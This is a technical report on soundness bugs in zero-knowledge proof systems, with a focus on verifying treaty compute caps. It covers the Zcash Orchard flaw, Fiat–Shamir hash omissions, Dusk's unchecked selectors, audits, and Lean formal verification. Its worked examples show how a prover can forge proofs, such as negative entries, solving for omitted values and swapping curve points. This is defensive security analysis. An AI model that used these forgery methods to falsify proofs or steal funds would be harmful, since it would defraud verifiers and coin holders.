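Groth16 does keep one advantage, which is that its verifier makes a single check. A STARK verifier has to rebuild hash paths, challenges and folds, which takes much more code and leaves more room for mistakes. To guard against such mistakes, the states might require both a STARK and a Bulletproof of each statement, about the same SHA-256 commitments, so that a forger would have to defeat both. Babbush and colleagues describe the same approach for digital signatures, where some designers combine an established scheme with a newer quantum-resistant one in case the newer one fails. However, a fault in either prover could make a compliant state look like a violator, so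 the parties would need a rule that gives a state time to repeat a failed proof.

### A live proof with shared randomness

States could also replace the Fiat–Shamir transform with live challenges to the prover. Before the session, every state, including the prover, publishes the hash of a secret random number for each round. In each round, the prover sends its commitments, then all the states reveal their numbers for that round, and the sum modulo a large prime is the challenge. Nobody can predict the challenge if even one number is random and stays secret until the reveal. Publishing the hashes first stops the last state to reveal from choosing a number that suits it. The prover's own number protects its privacy, because rivals who controlled all the challenges might pick ones that reveal something about the figures.

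A live prover cannot retry in private, so if a system has 60 bits of security, a cheating state has a 1 in 2^60 chance of succeeding, however much computing power it has. The attack by Khovratovich and colleagues also fails, because no circuit can calculate a number that other states have not yet revealed.

However, any state can stop the session by refusing to reveal its number. If the others continue without it, each state can choose between two sums by revealing or withholding. Nineteen colluding states would have 2^19 sums to choose from, which cuts 60 bits to 41 for that round. That is still one chance in about two trillion, but the rules for absent states matter. All the states would also need people and machines ready at the same time for perhaps 25 rounds per proof, with those machines connected to their rivals' machines.

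The biggest drawback is that the record convinces only the participants. A state that joins the treaty later cannot tell whether the others had agreed on the challenges beforehand. A Fiat–Shamir proof convinces anyone who trusts the hash function, at any time.

The states can get most of both benefits by mixing numbers revealed during the proof into the hash. The prover publishes the root of its table, the states reveal a joint number, and the prover includes that number in every later hash. Just before the spot checks, the states reveal a second joint number, which the prover also includes. A cheating state could then no longer retry the spot checks in private, though it could still retry the folding steps in between, so q has to be large. The result is an ordinary proof file, and a newcomer who suspects that the old members rigged the joint numbers still has the normal protection of Fiat–Shamir.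 The states have to meet online only twice per quarter.

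## Which programming mistakes make a verifier accept false proofs?

In most documented cases, a programmer left a constraint out of the circuit, so a prover could choose a value that the constraint should have fixed. In others, the verifier program left a value out of its hash or used a number from the proof without checking it. None of these mistakes involves a setup secret. The most serious recent one, in Zcash's Orchard pool, made counterfeiting possible for four years, even though Orchard needs no trusted setup.

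### A facility that used minus 40 units

Circuits calculate modulo a prime, so they have no negative numbers. Suppose the prime is 1,009 and a treaty caps each state at 100 units. A state's two facilities used 60 and 70 units, which is 30 over the cap in total. The state declares a third facility and enters 969 units for it, which equals −40 modulo 1,009. The circuit adds 60, 70 and 969 to get 1,099, which reduces to 90 and is under the cap. With a real prime of about 2^256, the false entry would have more than seventy digits, but the commitment would hide it.

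A range check prevents this. The programmer makes the prover supply each figure c a second time in binary, as seven digits b₀ to b₆, and adds these constraints:

> bᵢ · (bᵢ − 1) = 0 for each digit
>
> b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅ + 64b₆ = c

The first line allows only the digits 0 and 1, so the second allows only numbers from 0 to 127, which rules out 969. The total needs a check too. A circuit cannot directly test whether one number is smaller than another, so it calculates the unused allowance, 100 minus the total, and checks that this also fits in seven binary digits. For 60 and 70, the allowance is −30, which the circuit represents as 979, and that does not fit.

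A range check can also be too wide. Ten binary digits cover 0 to 1,023, which includes every remainder modulo 1,009, so 969 would pass. A reviewer who confirmed only that a range check exists would miss this mistake.

Scroll, a system that uses proofs to process Ethereum transactions cheaply, lacked a range check in a reusable component that tests whether one number is less than another. According to Chaliasos and colleagues, the component split the difference between the two numbers into bytes but did not force each byte to lie between 0 and 255. Its programmers had left that check to the circuits that used the component, while the programmers of those circuits assumed the component did it. A treaty circuit with the same gap would accept 979 as a single "byte", and therefore accept 130 as less than 100.

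The negative facility leaves some evidence, because an inspector who made the state open the third commitment would see 969, an impossible figure. Most of the other mistakes in this section would leave no such evidence.

### What the 141 flaws show

Chaliasos and colleagues gathered their 141 flaws from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects. They included only audit findings with critical or high impact. They sorted the flaws by layer, cause and the property each broke, and several researchers reviewed the sorting.

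| Layer | Flaws | Of these, break soundness | Of these, from audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 | 86 |
| Compiler and related tools | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Setup, prover and verifier programs | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Surrounding code | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 141 | 124 | 101 |

Under-constrained circuits account for 95 of the 99 circuit flaws and two thirds of all 141 flaws in the collection. The most common cause was a rule wrongly translated into equations (34 cases), followed by unconstrained inputs (25) and values that the program calculated correctly but never constrained (14). Only three of the 141 flaws leaked private data. If treaty software went wrong in the same proportions, the verifying states would carry nearly all of the risk.

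Tornado Cash, a service for private payments on Ethereum, had a flaw of the third kind in 2019. Its circuits were written in Circom, where the operator <-- gives a value to a variable, while <== also adds a constraint that the variable must have this value. In the code for a hash function, a programmer used <-- where <== was needed. A prover could therefore claim any output for the hash and withdraw money that nobody had deposited. Ordinary use did not reveal the problem, because the honest prover program calculated the right hash either way.

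The table's counts also depend on where people looked for flaws. Audits supplied 86 of the circuit flaws, while all six compiler flaws came from bug trackers. Chaliasos and colleagues say that security researchers have largely overlooked compilers, so the low count is weak evidence that compilers are safe. Three of the six compiler flaws made a compiler produce wrong constraints.

They also report that soundness bugs are of high severity on average. This is weak evidence of how often a flaw is serious, because they left out minor audit findings. Many of the flaws had no working exploit, so some may have been harder to exploit than they looked.

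This count dates from 2024, when Chaliasos and colleagues wrote that nobody had disclosed a malicious attack on such a system. That stopped being true with the thefts at Veil Cash and FoomCash in February 2026. All but a few of the flaws in the rest of this section also came to light after the count.

### Values missing from the hash

Many newer proof systems use a method called sumcheck to prove that a list of numbers has a certain total. With the figures 60 and 70 again, modulo 1,009, the prover commits to the line 60 + 10X, which equals 60 at X = 0 and 70 at X = 1. It claims a total of 130 and sends the value at 0, which is 60. The verifier subtracts 60 from 130 to get 70, the value at 1, and these two values determine the line. The verifier then picks a random point, say 5, where the line equals 110, and the prover opens its commitment at that point to show that the committed line also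 equals 110 there. A private version adds masks to hide the figures from the verifier.

To claim a total of 90, a state has to send a false value s at 0. The verifier then uses the line s + (90 − 2s)X, which must equal 110 at the point 5. Only s = 262 works, since 262 + 5·(90 − 524) = −1,908, which is 110 modulo 1,009. The state has to send s before it learns the point, so it can only guess.

Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the point comes from a hash of the prover's earlier messages. If the program leaves s out of that hash, the state can calculate the point first and then solve for s, for any total it likes.

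*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security company OtterSec, describes this type of mistake in six zkVMs, which are systems that prove the execution of ordinary programs.

| System | What the hash left out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums and polynomial values | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | The claimed total of each component | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program, its input and output, and the machine's final state | 31 October 2025 |
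| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Public inputs | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Results for memory reads, memory writes and table lookups | 5 March 2026 |

The forger always calculates the random challenges first and then solves for the omitted values. This means solving a small set of linear equations in Jolt and Nexus, and a quadratic equation in Ceno. OtterSec invited readers to use the flaws in Jolt and Nexus to forge a proof that Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true, has a counterexample.

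In Expander and Binius64, the omitted value was the statement itself, which for a compute cap would be the cap and the three commitments. A state could fix the rest of the proof first, then look for a false public input that fits it. In Binius64, the input only had to satisfy a single equation over hundreds of bits, so there were usually many that fit.

Treaty parties could block that variant by requiring each state to publish its commitments before the others reveal a joint random number that goes into the hash. The state could not then change the public input after learning the challenges. This would not help with Jolt's mistake, where the prover supplies the omitted values inside the proof.

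Programmers have known about this type of mistake for years. In 2022, researchers disclosed that several programs for PLONK and other proof systems had left public values out of the hash, a flaw they called Frozen Heart. OtterSec gives several reasons why it keeps happening. Papers on proof systems usually describe a live verifier and do not list what a program should hash. In software made of many modules, each module's programmers may assume that another module hashes a value. Since every hash takes time, programmers are also under pressure to leave out values that seem harmless to omit.

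Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they run an honest prover, whose proofs pass with or without the omitted value. Testing with random changes to a proof also misses it, because a forgery requires one exact solution among an enormous number of wrong ones. Each repair took only a line or two of code.

Some software, including Halo 2, reduces the danger by automatically adding every value to the hash as the prover writes it into the proof. Binius64 worked roughly this way too, but its verifier received the public inputs separately from the proof, so the hash did not include them.

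The repaired verifier would reject honest stored proofs along with forged ones, because adding a value to the hash changes every later challenge. All the states would therefore have to prove their old statements again, as they would after a flaw in the circuit or the setup.

zkSecurity found a soundness bug, which it calls the "phantom challenge", in the program that the Solana blockchain uses to check proofs about encrypted amounts.

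### Dusk's verifier trusted four numbers from the prover

A verifier can also hash everything correctly but use a number that nobody has checked. Dusk, a blockchain with private payments whose coins were worth about $60 million, had this flaw. *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, by Sheoran and Wik, shows how a forger could have created coins from nothing.

PLONK describes a circuit as a table in which each row adds or multiplies, depending on public switches called selectors. Because the selectors define the circuit, the verifying key contains commitments to them. To check a proof, Dusk's verifier needed the selectors' values at a random point, and the prover sent them. The verifier should have checked each value against its commitment in the key. It made this kind of check for eleven other numbers in the proof but not for four selector values.

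A forger could therefore follow the protocol with meaningless data until the random point was known, then pick a selector value that made the final equation balance. For example, if the left side came to 20 plus 7 times that value and the right side came to 83, the forger would send 9. This one number could make up for any violation elsewhere in the circuit. A state that forged a treaty proof this way would in effect be choosing the rule that the verifiers checked.

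Sheoran and Wik tested the attack on a local copy of the network with two empty wallets. They forged a proof to give one wallet 2,000 coins and sent 1,337 of them to the other, which showed the payment as confirmed. They reported the flaw on 13 February 2026, and Dusk's programmers fixed the code the next day.

Auditors had reviewed the proof library in December 2023 and the payment system built on it in September 2024. Sheoran and Wik suggest that reviewers knew selectors were public and assumed the verifier already had them. This assumption holds for textbook PLONK and for the widely used library gnark, whose verifier works directly with the commitments in the key. Dusk had added extra types of row that made this harder, and its programmers had the prover send the selector values instead.

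In Jellyfish, another PLONK library, Sheoran and Wik found that 9 of 15 values were missing from a hash. As far as they know, nobody was using that part of the library. An older, related flaw, found in 2021 in the PLONK verifier of the company Aztec, let a forger get a proof accepted by setting two of its elements to zero.

Reviewers can look for such gaps mechanically by listing every number in a proof and identifying where the verifier calculates it or checks it against a commitment. Similarly, listing every value that a setup publishes would have exposed Zcash's bypass elements. The list for a Groth16 proof has only three entries, while the list for a STARK has thousands, though these fall into a few groups that the program treats alike.

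### Two numbers that look the same to the circuit

The code around the verifier program must handle numbers the same way the circuit does. Zkdrops, a tool for giving out digital tokens privately, was meant to let each user claim tokens once. The user submitted a number called a nullifier with the proof, and the program refused any nullifier it had already recorded. But the program could store numbers larger than the circuit's prime. If the prime were 1,009, the program would treat 5 and 1,014 as different numbers, while the circuit would treat both as 5. A user could then claim once with 5 and again with 1,014, using the same proof.

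Treaty software might keep a similar list to stop states from resubmitting last quarter's commitments and proof. A state could get around the list by adding the prime to one of the old commitments and submitting the old proof again. The altered commitment would not be on the list, and the verifier program would output 1. One line of code that rejects any input greater than or equal to the prime would prevent this.

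Semaphore, a tool for proving membership of a group anonymously, had the opposite problem. Its verifier rejected oversized inputs, but the surrounding program let users create groups with oversized ID numbers, so members of those groups could never get a proof accepted. In treaty verification, such a mistake could make a compliant state look like a violator.

### Orchard checked the wrong point

Like the flaw in Tornado Cash, the flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool arose because a programmer assigned a value without constraining it. OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The fuller advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), explains how the flaw worked.

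Orchard holds money in private records called notes. Whoever spends a note publishes a nullifier, which the circuit calculates from the note and a private key, nk. The network rejects repeated nullifiers. This prevents double-spending only if each note has exactly one nullifier, so the circuit must ensure that the spender uses the note's own nk.

It does this through the note's address, which contains two curve points, g and pk. The circuit calculates a third value, the viewing key ivk, from nk and another key, then requires:

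> pk = ivk · g

If the spender enters a wrong nk, ivk comes out wrong as well, and the equation fails.

Multiplying the curve point g by a large number takes many steps, each of which uses g. For the middle steps, the prover writes g into every row of a table. The constraints forced these copies to equal one another but not to equal g, so a cheating spender could replace g with any other point in every row.

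Suppose that, modulo 97, g hides 10 and the correct ivk is 7, so pk hides 70. The spender picks a false nk, which gives an ivk of 9. With the real g, the product would be 90 and the check would fail. So the spender divides 70 by 9 modulo 97, which gives 94, and writes 94 into the rows instead of 10. The circuit calculates 9 · 94 = 846, which is 70 modulo 97, and accepts. In the real circuit, the spender can manipulate only the middle part of the calculation, but can still solve for a point that gives the right result. Each false nk produces a new nullifier, so the spender can spend the same note repeatedly.

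The flaw also made theft possible. The viewing key depends partly on the key that authorizes payments, so a thief could substitute their own key and sign for somebody else's note. The thief would have to know the note's contents, which they might learn by breaking into the owner's wallet software. Keeping the spending key on a separate device would not have prevented the theft.

The circuit for a compute cap has the same weak point, because it uses each facility's figure twice. For the third facility, it runs 860 through the commitment function to check it against the published commitment, and it also adds 860 to the total. Unless a constraint forces the two values to be equal, a state can enter 860 for the check and 390 for the total. An inspector who opened that facility's commitment would still find its true usage.

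Penumbra, another private payment system, had a flaw at the same place in its circuit as Orchard. The program calculated ivk from nk outside the circuit and put the result back in without a constraint, so a dishonest user could have made false nullifiers and spent notes twice. Chaliasos and colleagues described this case, which came from a 2023 audit, two years before anyone noticed the flaw in Orchard.

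### How Taylor Hornby found it

In March 2026, a researcher working with AI tools found a critical flaw in Zcash's main software that had gone unnoticed for about six years, according to Crypto Valley Journal (2026). In April, the Swiss non-profit Shielded Labs hired Taylor Hornby, a security engineer who had worked for Electric Coin Company, to look for more flaws. Hornby found the flaw in the Orchard circuit on 29 May, during a targeted review using Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model Anthropic had released the day before.

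Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that he also wrote a complete exploit with the model's help. He ran it on a private test network on his own computer, where it produced as much counterfeit money as he wanted. It would have worked the same way on the real network. The test showed that an attacker could really use the mistake, which is still unknown for many of the 141 flaws in the 2024 study.

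Both the model and Hornby's expertise contributed to the discovery. He knew Zcash well and had built his own software and prompts to direct the model. According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), earlier reviews of the same circuit with older models had missed the flaw, as had years of review by people. BlockSec concludes that experts and AI work best together. That conclusion suits its business, because it sells security audits, but the facts of this case support it. An intelligence service with good cryptographers and a new model could therefore search a treaty's circuit as quickly as its defenders could.

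### The freeze and the corrected circuit

Shortly before midnight, Hornby reported the flaw to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), the company that employs Zcash's main developers. Three of its engineers confirmed it within hours, according to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*. Two of them, Jack Grigg and Daira-Emma Hopwood, had helped invent Halo 2.

The engineers froze Orchard before publishing a corrected circuit, because anyone comparing the new circuit with the old one would have seen the flaw, and the network would have stayed open to attack until everyone had upgraded. After private talks with miners and exchanges, they released an update that made the network reject every Orchard transaction. ZODL's founder Josh Swihart said in The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* that this reduced the risk of an attack without revealing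 the whole problem.

Crypto Valley Journal reports that a first attempt at the freeze failed on the evening of 1 June because of poor coordination, and a second took effect early on 2 June. For about an hour afterwards, part of the network followed a different version of the blockchain, and miners lost 37 blocks. Payments outside Orchard continued throughout.

The corrected circuit went live on 3 June, and Orchard reopened after about a day. The programmers had changed only the first row, replacing a function that assigns a value with one that also adds a constraint. The other rows already had to match the first, so this tied all of them to g. Even this small change produced a new verifying key, which every computer checking the network had to adopt. The Zcash software still contains the old key, under a name that begins with "Insecure", to process blocks from before the repair.

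The repair took less than five days, and the public learned the details on 4 June. Zcash's earlier flaw had taken eight months to repair. Orchard's programmers also warned the makers of other systems that used the same technology. Zcash's coin, ZEC, lost more than 40% of its value after the disclosure, according to BlockSec, although nobody had found a forged coin.

### Could the counterfeiting have been "unlimited"?

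Wilcox and colleagues write that an attacker could have created an "unlimited" amount of ZEC within Orchard, while OSV's advisory states that unbounded inflation of the total supply was impossible. Both statements are correct. Nothing limited the sum of the notes inside the pool, but the turnstile, Zcash's public count of coins entering and leaving the pool, limited what an attacker could withdraw to what other people had put in.

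Suppose honest users have deposited 100 coins. A forger creates 1,000 more inside the pool and withdraws 60. The turnstile allows this, and the public count of coins inside and outside the pool still gives the correct total. But the honest users, who hold notes for 100 coins, can now withdraw only 40. The pool held more than 4.5 million ZEC at the time, over a quarter of all ZEC in circulation, and a forger could have taken roughly that much at most.

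For the same reason, the public count confirmed only that withdrawals had not exceeded deposits, as with the 2018 flaw. Some reassurances suggest more than this. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply* reports that the Zcash Foundation said the turnstile had confirmed an intact supply.

Wilcox and colleagues consider earlier exploitation unlikely. They argue that many of the best cryptographers had missed the flaw, that Hornby had been looking for this kind of mistake with very recent tools, and that the repair came quickly. The last two points apply only to the days around the discovery. For the four years before that, their argument is that the flaw was hard to find, which was also the argument made about the 2018 flaw.

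Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, writes that there is no way to know whether anyone exploited the vulnerability. The old proofs would not show it, because a false nullifier looks like any other number. Shielded Labs has proposed moving all the coins to a new pool to find out whether any are counterfeit. zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* reports a machine-checked proof that the circuit's constraints now enforce its rules.

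## How much assurance do audits and formal verification give?

Formal verification can rule out a missing constraint for every possible input, which no audit can do. But the guarantee holds only for the formal statement somebody wrote and the version of the circuit they checked. Checking the rest of the software still depends on people reading the code, lately with help from AI models.

### What auditors find and what they miss

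Auditors reported 101 of the 141 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected, but nobody knows what share of all flaws they catch, because a flaw they miss stays unknown until somebody else finds it. Several flaws have turned up in code that had passed review. Auditors reviewed Dusk's proof library and payment system without noticing the four unchecked selector values, and Zcash's bypass elements went unnoticed for years.

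The Orchard circuit had also been through extensive audits before Taylor Hornby found its flaw, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026). That description is hard to weigh without knowing whether the auditors' contract covered the multiplication code with the missing constraint, how long they had, and whether they tried to write a cheating prover.

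zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) gives these details for a later review. Two consultants worked for one week, starting on 8 June 2026, five days after the corrected circuit went live. They covered the circuit, the Halo 2 components it uses, the verifier program and the surrounding Orchard code, and concentrated on the places where they most expected soundness bugs. They found nothing that endangered the deployed pool, but they warn that an area without findings may still have problems.

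At the client's request, the reviewers did not examine the parts of the Halo 2 library that Orchard does not use, including its SHA-256 circuit. According to zkSecurity, this circuit is known to have serious soundness problems. A treaty might well use SHA-256 commitments, and programmers who knew only that the library had passed a review could use the circuit in a cap proof, which could then be forged.

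One of the four findings bears directly on a compute cap. In Halo 2 code, a programmer can give a component a number that only helps the honest prover fill in its table. Unless the component adds a constraint, a dishonest prover can put a different number in the table. The consultants gave one secret number to two multiplications, as a programmer might do to show that two points hide the same number, and the circuit accepted 5·G for the first and 11·H for the second. Orchard never relies on two such multiplications matching. A cap circuit might rely on the figure in a commitment matching the figure in the total, and using the same variable for both in the source code would not guarantee that they match.

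The consultants also found that Orchard's low-level verifier accepts a proof with extra bytes at the end. Zcash checks the length elsewhere. But if treaty software lacked that check and detected repeated proofs by hashing the file, a state could add one byte to last quarter's file and pass it off as new.

### Tools that search for missing constraints

Some missing constraints follow a pattern that a program can search for. Take a component that outputs b = 1 if x is zero and b = 0 otherwise. The prover supplies a helper number h, and the constraints, here modulo 97, are:

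> b = 1 − x·h
>
> b·x = 0

For x = 5, the second constraint forces b to be 0. The prover has to supply h = 39, since 5 · 39 = 195, which is 1 modulo 97. If the programmer forgets the second constraint, the prover can still use 39, but can also use h = 0 and get b = 1, which would mean that 5 is zero. A program can search for inputs like this one that allow two outputs.

*Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Pailoor, Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program, called QED². It takes the equations that a compiler produces and tries either to prove that the inputs determine every output or to find two witnesses with the same inputs and different outputs. It succeeded on 70% of 163 circuits written in Circom and gave no answer on the rest. It found eight previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used circuits.

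A circuit can also determine its outputs uniquely and still be wrong. In a cap circuit without a range check, for example, the false figure of 969 for a third facility always gives the same total modulo 1,009, so a search for ambiguous outputs would miss the flaw.

In Orchard, a prover could swap the point being multiplied partway through a multiplication, so the circuit accepted many products for the same inputs. A uniqueness search on that component should find this flaw if it could handle hundreds of steps of curve arithmetic. Simpler tools for Halo 2, which look for table cells that no constraint touches, would have missed it because constraints tied each wrong copy of the point to its neighbors.

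### What AI-assisted searches found in 2026

Two months before Hornby's discovery, the security researcher Alex "Scalar" Sol used AI to find a flaw in zcashd, one of the two programs that Zcash's computers ran. Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, explain that zcashd processed each new block in two passes. To save time, it left the check of proofs from Sprout, Zcash's oldest private pool, until the second pass. But the first pass could mark the whole block as checked, which made the second pass stop before it checked those proofs. From July 2020, a miner could have put an invalid Sprout withdrawal into a block, and zcashd would have accepted it. The pool still held about 25,000 ZEC.

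The circuit and the verifier program were correct, but the surrounding code did not run the verifier. The blockchain still contained all the proofs, so anyone could check them later with a correct program. Wilcox and colleagues could therefore say for certain that nobody had used the flaw, which is impossible for Orchard.

*Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) describes four more problems that Sol reported in April. One could switch off the turnstile. When a computer running zcashd received a block header it had seen before, which happens in normal traffic, it could reset the recorded balance of each pool to "unknown" and then skip the withdrawal check for those pools. Jayu and colleagues considered this harmless by itself, since a thief would also need a way to create false coins.

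In Orchard, zcashd contained both flaws for almost twenty months, from August 2024, when the turnstile bug entered the software, until April 2026, when miners installed the repair. Zebra, the other program, would have rejected an excessive withdrawal, and the blockchain would have visibly split. Jayu and colleagues report that no such split occurred.

They do not say whether Sol used AI for the April findings, but they used Claude Opus 4.6 for part of their own analysis and repairs. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* (2026) reports another case from February. The company Octane disclosed that its AI had found a bug in the Ethereum program Nethermind that could have stopped about 38% of Ethereum's validators from producing their own blocks. An AI scanner at zkSecurity flagged two of the four problems in the June review.

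Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because people rarely announce searches that find nothing. The accounts also come mostly from the people involved, and CryptoSlate notes that Zcash has not independently verified what AI contributed to Hornby's discovery. But the searches cost little compared with the harm of a missed flaw, and a hostile state can run them too, so treaty parties should repeat them whenever a better model comes out, including on circuits in which the previous model found no flaws.

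### How formal verification works

Audits and searches look for cases in which the software goes wrong, while formal verification proves that no such case exists. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof.

The first step is to write the specification, which states what the circuit should do. For the component above, b should equal 1 if x is zero and 0 otherwise. The second step is to write the circuit's constraints in Lean, here b = 1 − x·h and b·x = 0. zkSecurity uses this component to introduce Clean, its framework for such proofs.

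The third step is to prove two theorems, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the specification holds whenever the constraints hold, whatever h the prover picks. Completeness means that an honest prover can always satisfy the constraints. The soundness proof has two cases. If x is zero, the first constraint gives b = 1. If x is not zero, the second gives b = 0, because a product modulo a prime is zero only if one of the factors is. Without the second constraint, the second case cannot be proved, so attempting the proof reveals the missing constraint even if no test would have.

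A Lean proof can contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and it can rely on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Anyone judging a Lean proof should look for both.

Nethermind's *Formally Verifying Zero-Knowledge Circuits* applies this process to an 8-bit addition circuit. Nethermind's tool reads the constraints directly from unmodified code written with Plonky3, a toolkit for STARKs. This avoids copying the constraints by hand, where a person may write down what the programmer meant instead of what the code does.

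In 2008, the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that formalizing one printed page of textbook mathematics usually took a week. AI models now write many of the proofs, which adds little risk because the kernel rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it. A wrong specification is more dangerous. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Lecture notes from MIT call this specification risk.

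Programmers can also check the mathematics behind a proof system in Lean. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using the AI model to formalize the main theorems of VEIL, a compiler that adds privacy to certain proofs and is unrelated to Veil Cash. The theorems rest on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for peer review. Formalization could have exposed the false lemma behind BCTV14, because nobody could have proved it in Lean.

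### The one-week proof of Orchard

*Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, by oxarbitrage, describes six sets of Lean proofs written before Orchard's flaw was found, covering Orchard from the elliptic curves up to the Halo 2 components. Lean's kernel had accepted every theorem, and none contained a "sorry", which marks an unfinished proof. The missing constraint still stayed in Orchard until Hornby found it, because none of the theorems addressed it.

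The June review by zkSecurity went further and included soundness and completeness proofs for the entire corrected circuit and every component it uses. The proofs contain no "sorry", the placeholder for an unproven step, and rely on one axiom about the number of points on the curve, which zkSecurity calls benign. zkSecurity considers the proofs the review's most important result and says they give it high confidence in the circuit.

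zkSecurity also states two main limitations. The consultants translated the circuit into Lean by hand with the help of AI, and no program checks that the translation matches the Rust code that Zcash runs. They could have verified a different circuit by accident. Orchard's own flaw shows how this might happen. A translator who assumed, like the original programmers, that the first row of the table held the right point could have added the missing constraint without noticing. The proof would then have succeeded for the translation and said nothing about the real circuit.

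zkSecurity had told the AI to follow the source code closely, and believes the process would very probably have exposed any soundness gap in the complete circuit. One way to test that belief would be to run the same process on the uncorrected circuit and see whether the proof fails.

The other limitation is that people did not write or review every specification. They reviewed and helped write the one for the complete circuit, but a mistake in a component can stay hidden if the complete circuit never triggers it. During the review, consultants found such a mistake in Sinsemilla, Orchard's hash function, which starts from a fixed curve point Q and adds the message to it piece by piece. An empty message should return Q, but the code left one coordinate unconstrained, and the consultants got it to return −Q.

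The soundness theorem for this component is therefore false for empty messages. The AI models' Lean version requires at least one piece in every message, and with that condition the proof succeeded. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the bug does not affect the pool. But a programmer who heard only that the hash circuit had a soundness proof could use the circuit in another project and inherit the bug.

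A tool for linking a proof to the code already existed. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) introduces Halva, which extracts the constraints from Halo 2 circuits into Lean. zkSecurity is now working with the Tachyon Foundation on a version of the Orchard proof that a program checks against the real constraints, with specifications that people review at every level.

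### The Ironwood proof

On 28 July 2026, Zcash opened a new pool, Ironwood, and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that Ironwood reuses the corrected Orchard circuit and Halo 2 with minor changes, and that the pool has been through formal verification.

We can't tell much from that alone about what the proof covers, because formal verification of a payment system can mean different things. StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* reports more than 230 theorems about another private payment system. Its engineers modeled the pool as a set of permitted actions, such as creating a note, and proved that no sequence of those actions can forge a note. This proof shows that the rules are sound, but not that a circuit enforces them.

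Sean Bowe, who helped repair Zcash's first flaw, said the Ironwood work had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" and was more than a proof that the SNARK is sound. If he is right, it covers more than the June proof of the Orchard circuit. The guarantee still depends on Halo 2's unproven assumptions about discrete logarithms and the Fiat–Shamir hash. The Ironwood pool includes a way to recover funds if quantum computers break the discrete logarithm assumption.

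The word "undetectable" also limits Bowe's claim. The claim does not cover bugs like the one that made zcashd skip the Sprout checks, because any forged proof would have stayed on the blockchain for others to find. The programs that run Ironwood could contain similar flaws even if the claim is true.

The claims also affect the price of the coin. On 7 July, Project Tachyon, one of the groups behind the work, published details of the verification, and ZEC rose by more than 12% that day, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). Project Tachyon said that AI-assisted proof writing had reduced years of work to weeks. The one-week Orchard proof is consistent with this, but a treaty should rely on the Lean files and the review of their specifications, not on an announcement.

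### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems in which several computers cooperate to store or process data. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols themselves.

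These systems did not involve zero-knowledge proofs, but the Zcash cases of 2026 look similar. The Sprout checks failed in the code around the verifier, and a condition in the formal version hid the Sinsemilla bug. Treaty parties should expect mistakes at the edges of whatever they verify and put their best reviewers there.

### A theorem for the compute cap

Suppose the three commitments in the running example are SHA-256 hashes. It would be almost worthless to prove only that whenever the constraints hold, there exist three figures that match the commitments and add up to no more than the cap, though a first specification might plausibly say this. A 256-bit hash has so many possible inputs that, for almost any figure, some random number probably exists that makes it match a given commitment, even though nobody could find that number. With Pedersen commitments, every figure matches every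 commitment, so the theorem would hold even for a circuit with no constraints at all.

The specification has to concern the figures the prover actually used:

> For any cap N from 0 to 65,535 and any three commitments, if the values in the circuit's table satisfy every constraint, then the entries for c₁, c₂ and c₃ are whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and their sum, added as ordinary whole numbers, is at most N. Each commitment Cᵢ is then also the SHA-256 hash of the entry for cᵢ followed by the entry for rᵢ.

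The condition on the entries rules out a negative figure for any facility. Requiring the same entry cᵢ in the hash and in the sum rules out using 860 in one and 390 in the other. Adding the entries as ordinary whole numbers prevents the total from wrapping around the prime. This is easy with a prime of about 2^256, since three entries add up to at most 196,605. Some STARKs use primes of about 2^31, where the sum could wrap around with roughly 32,000 facilities. Zellic, a security company that verified an addition circuit for Plonky2, the predecessor of Plonky3, also had to deal with wraparound.

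The parties also need a completeness theorem, which establishes that any state with a total at or under the cap can fill in the table. Without it, a mistake in the circuit could make a compliant state look like a violator.

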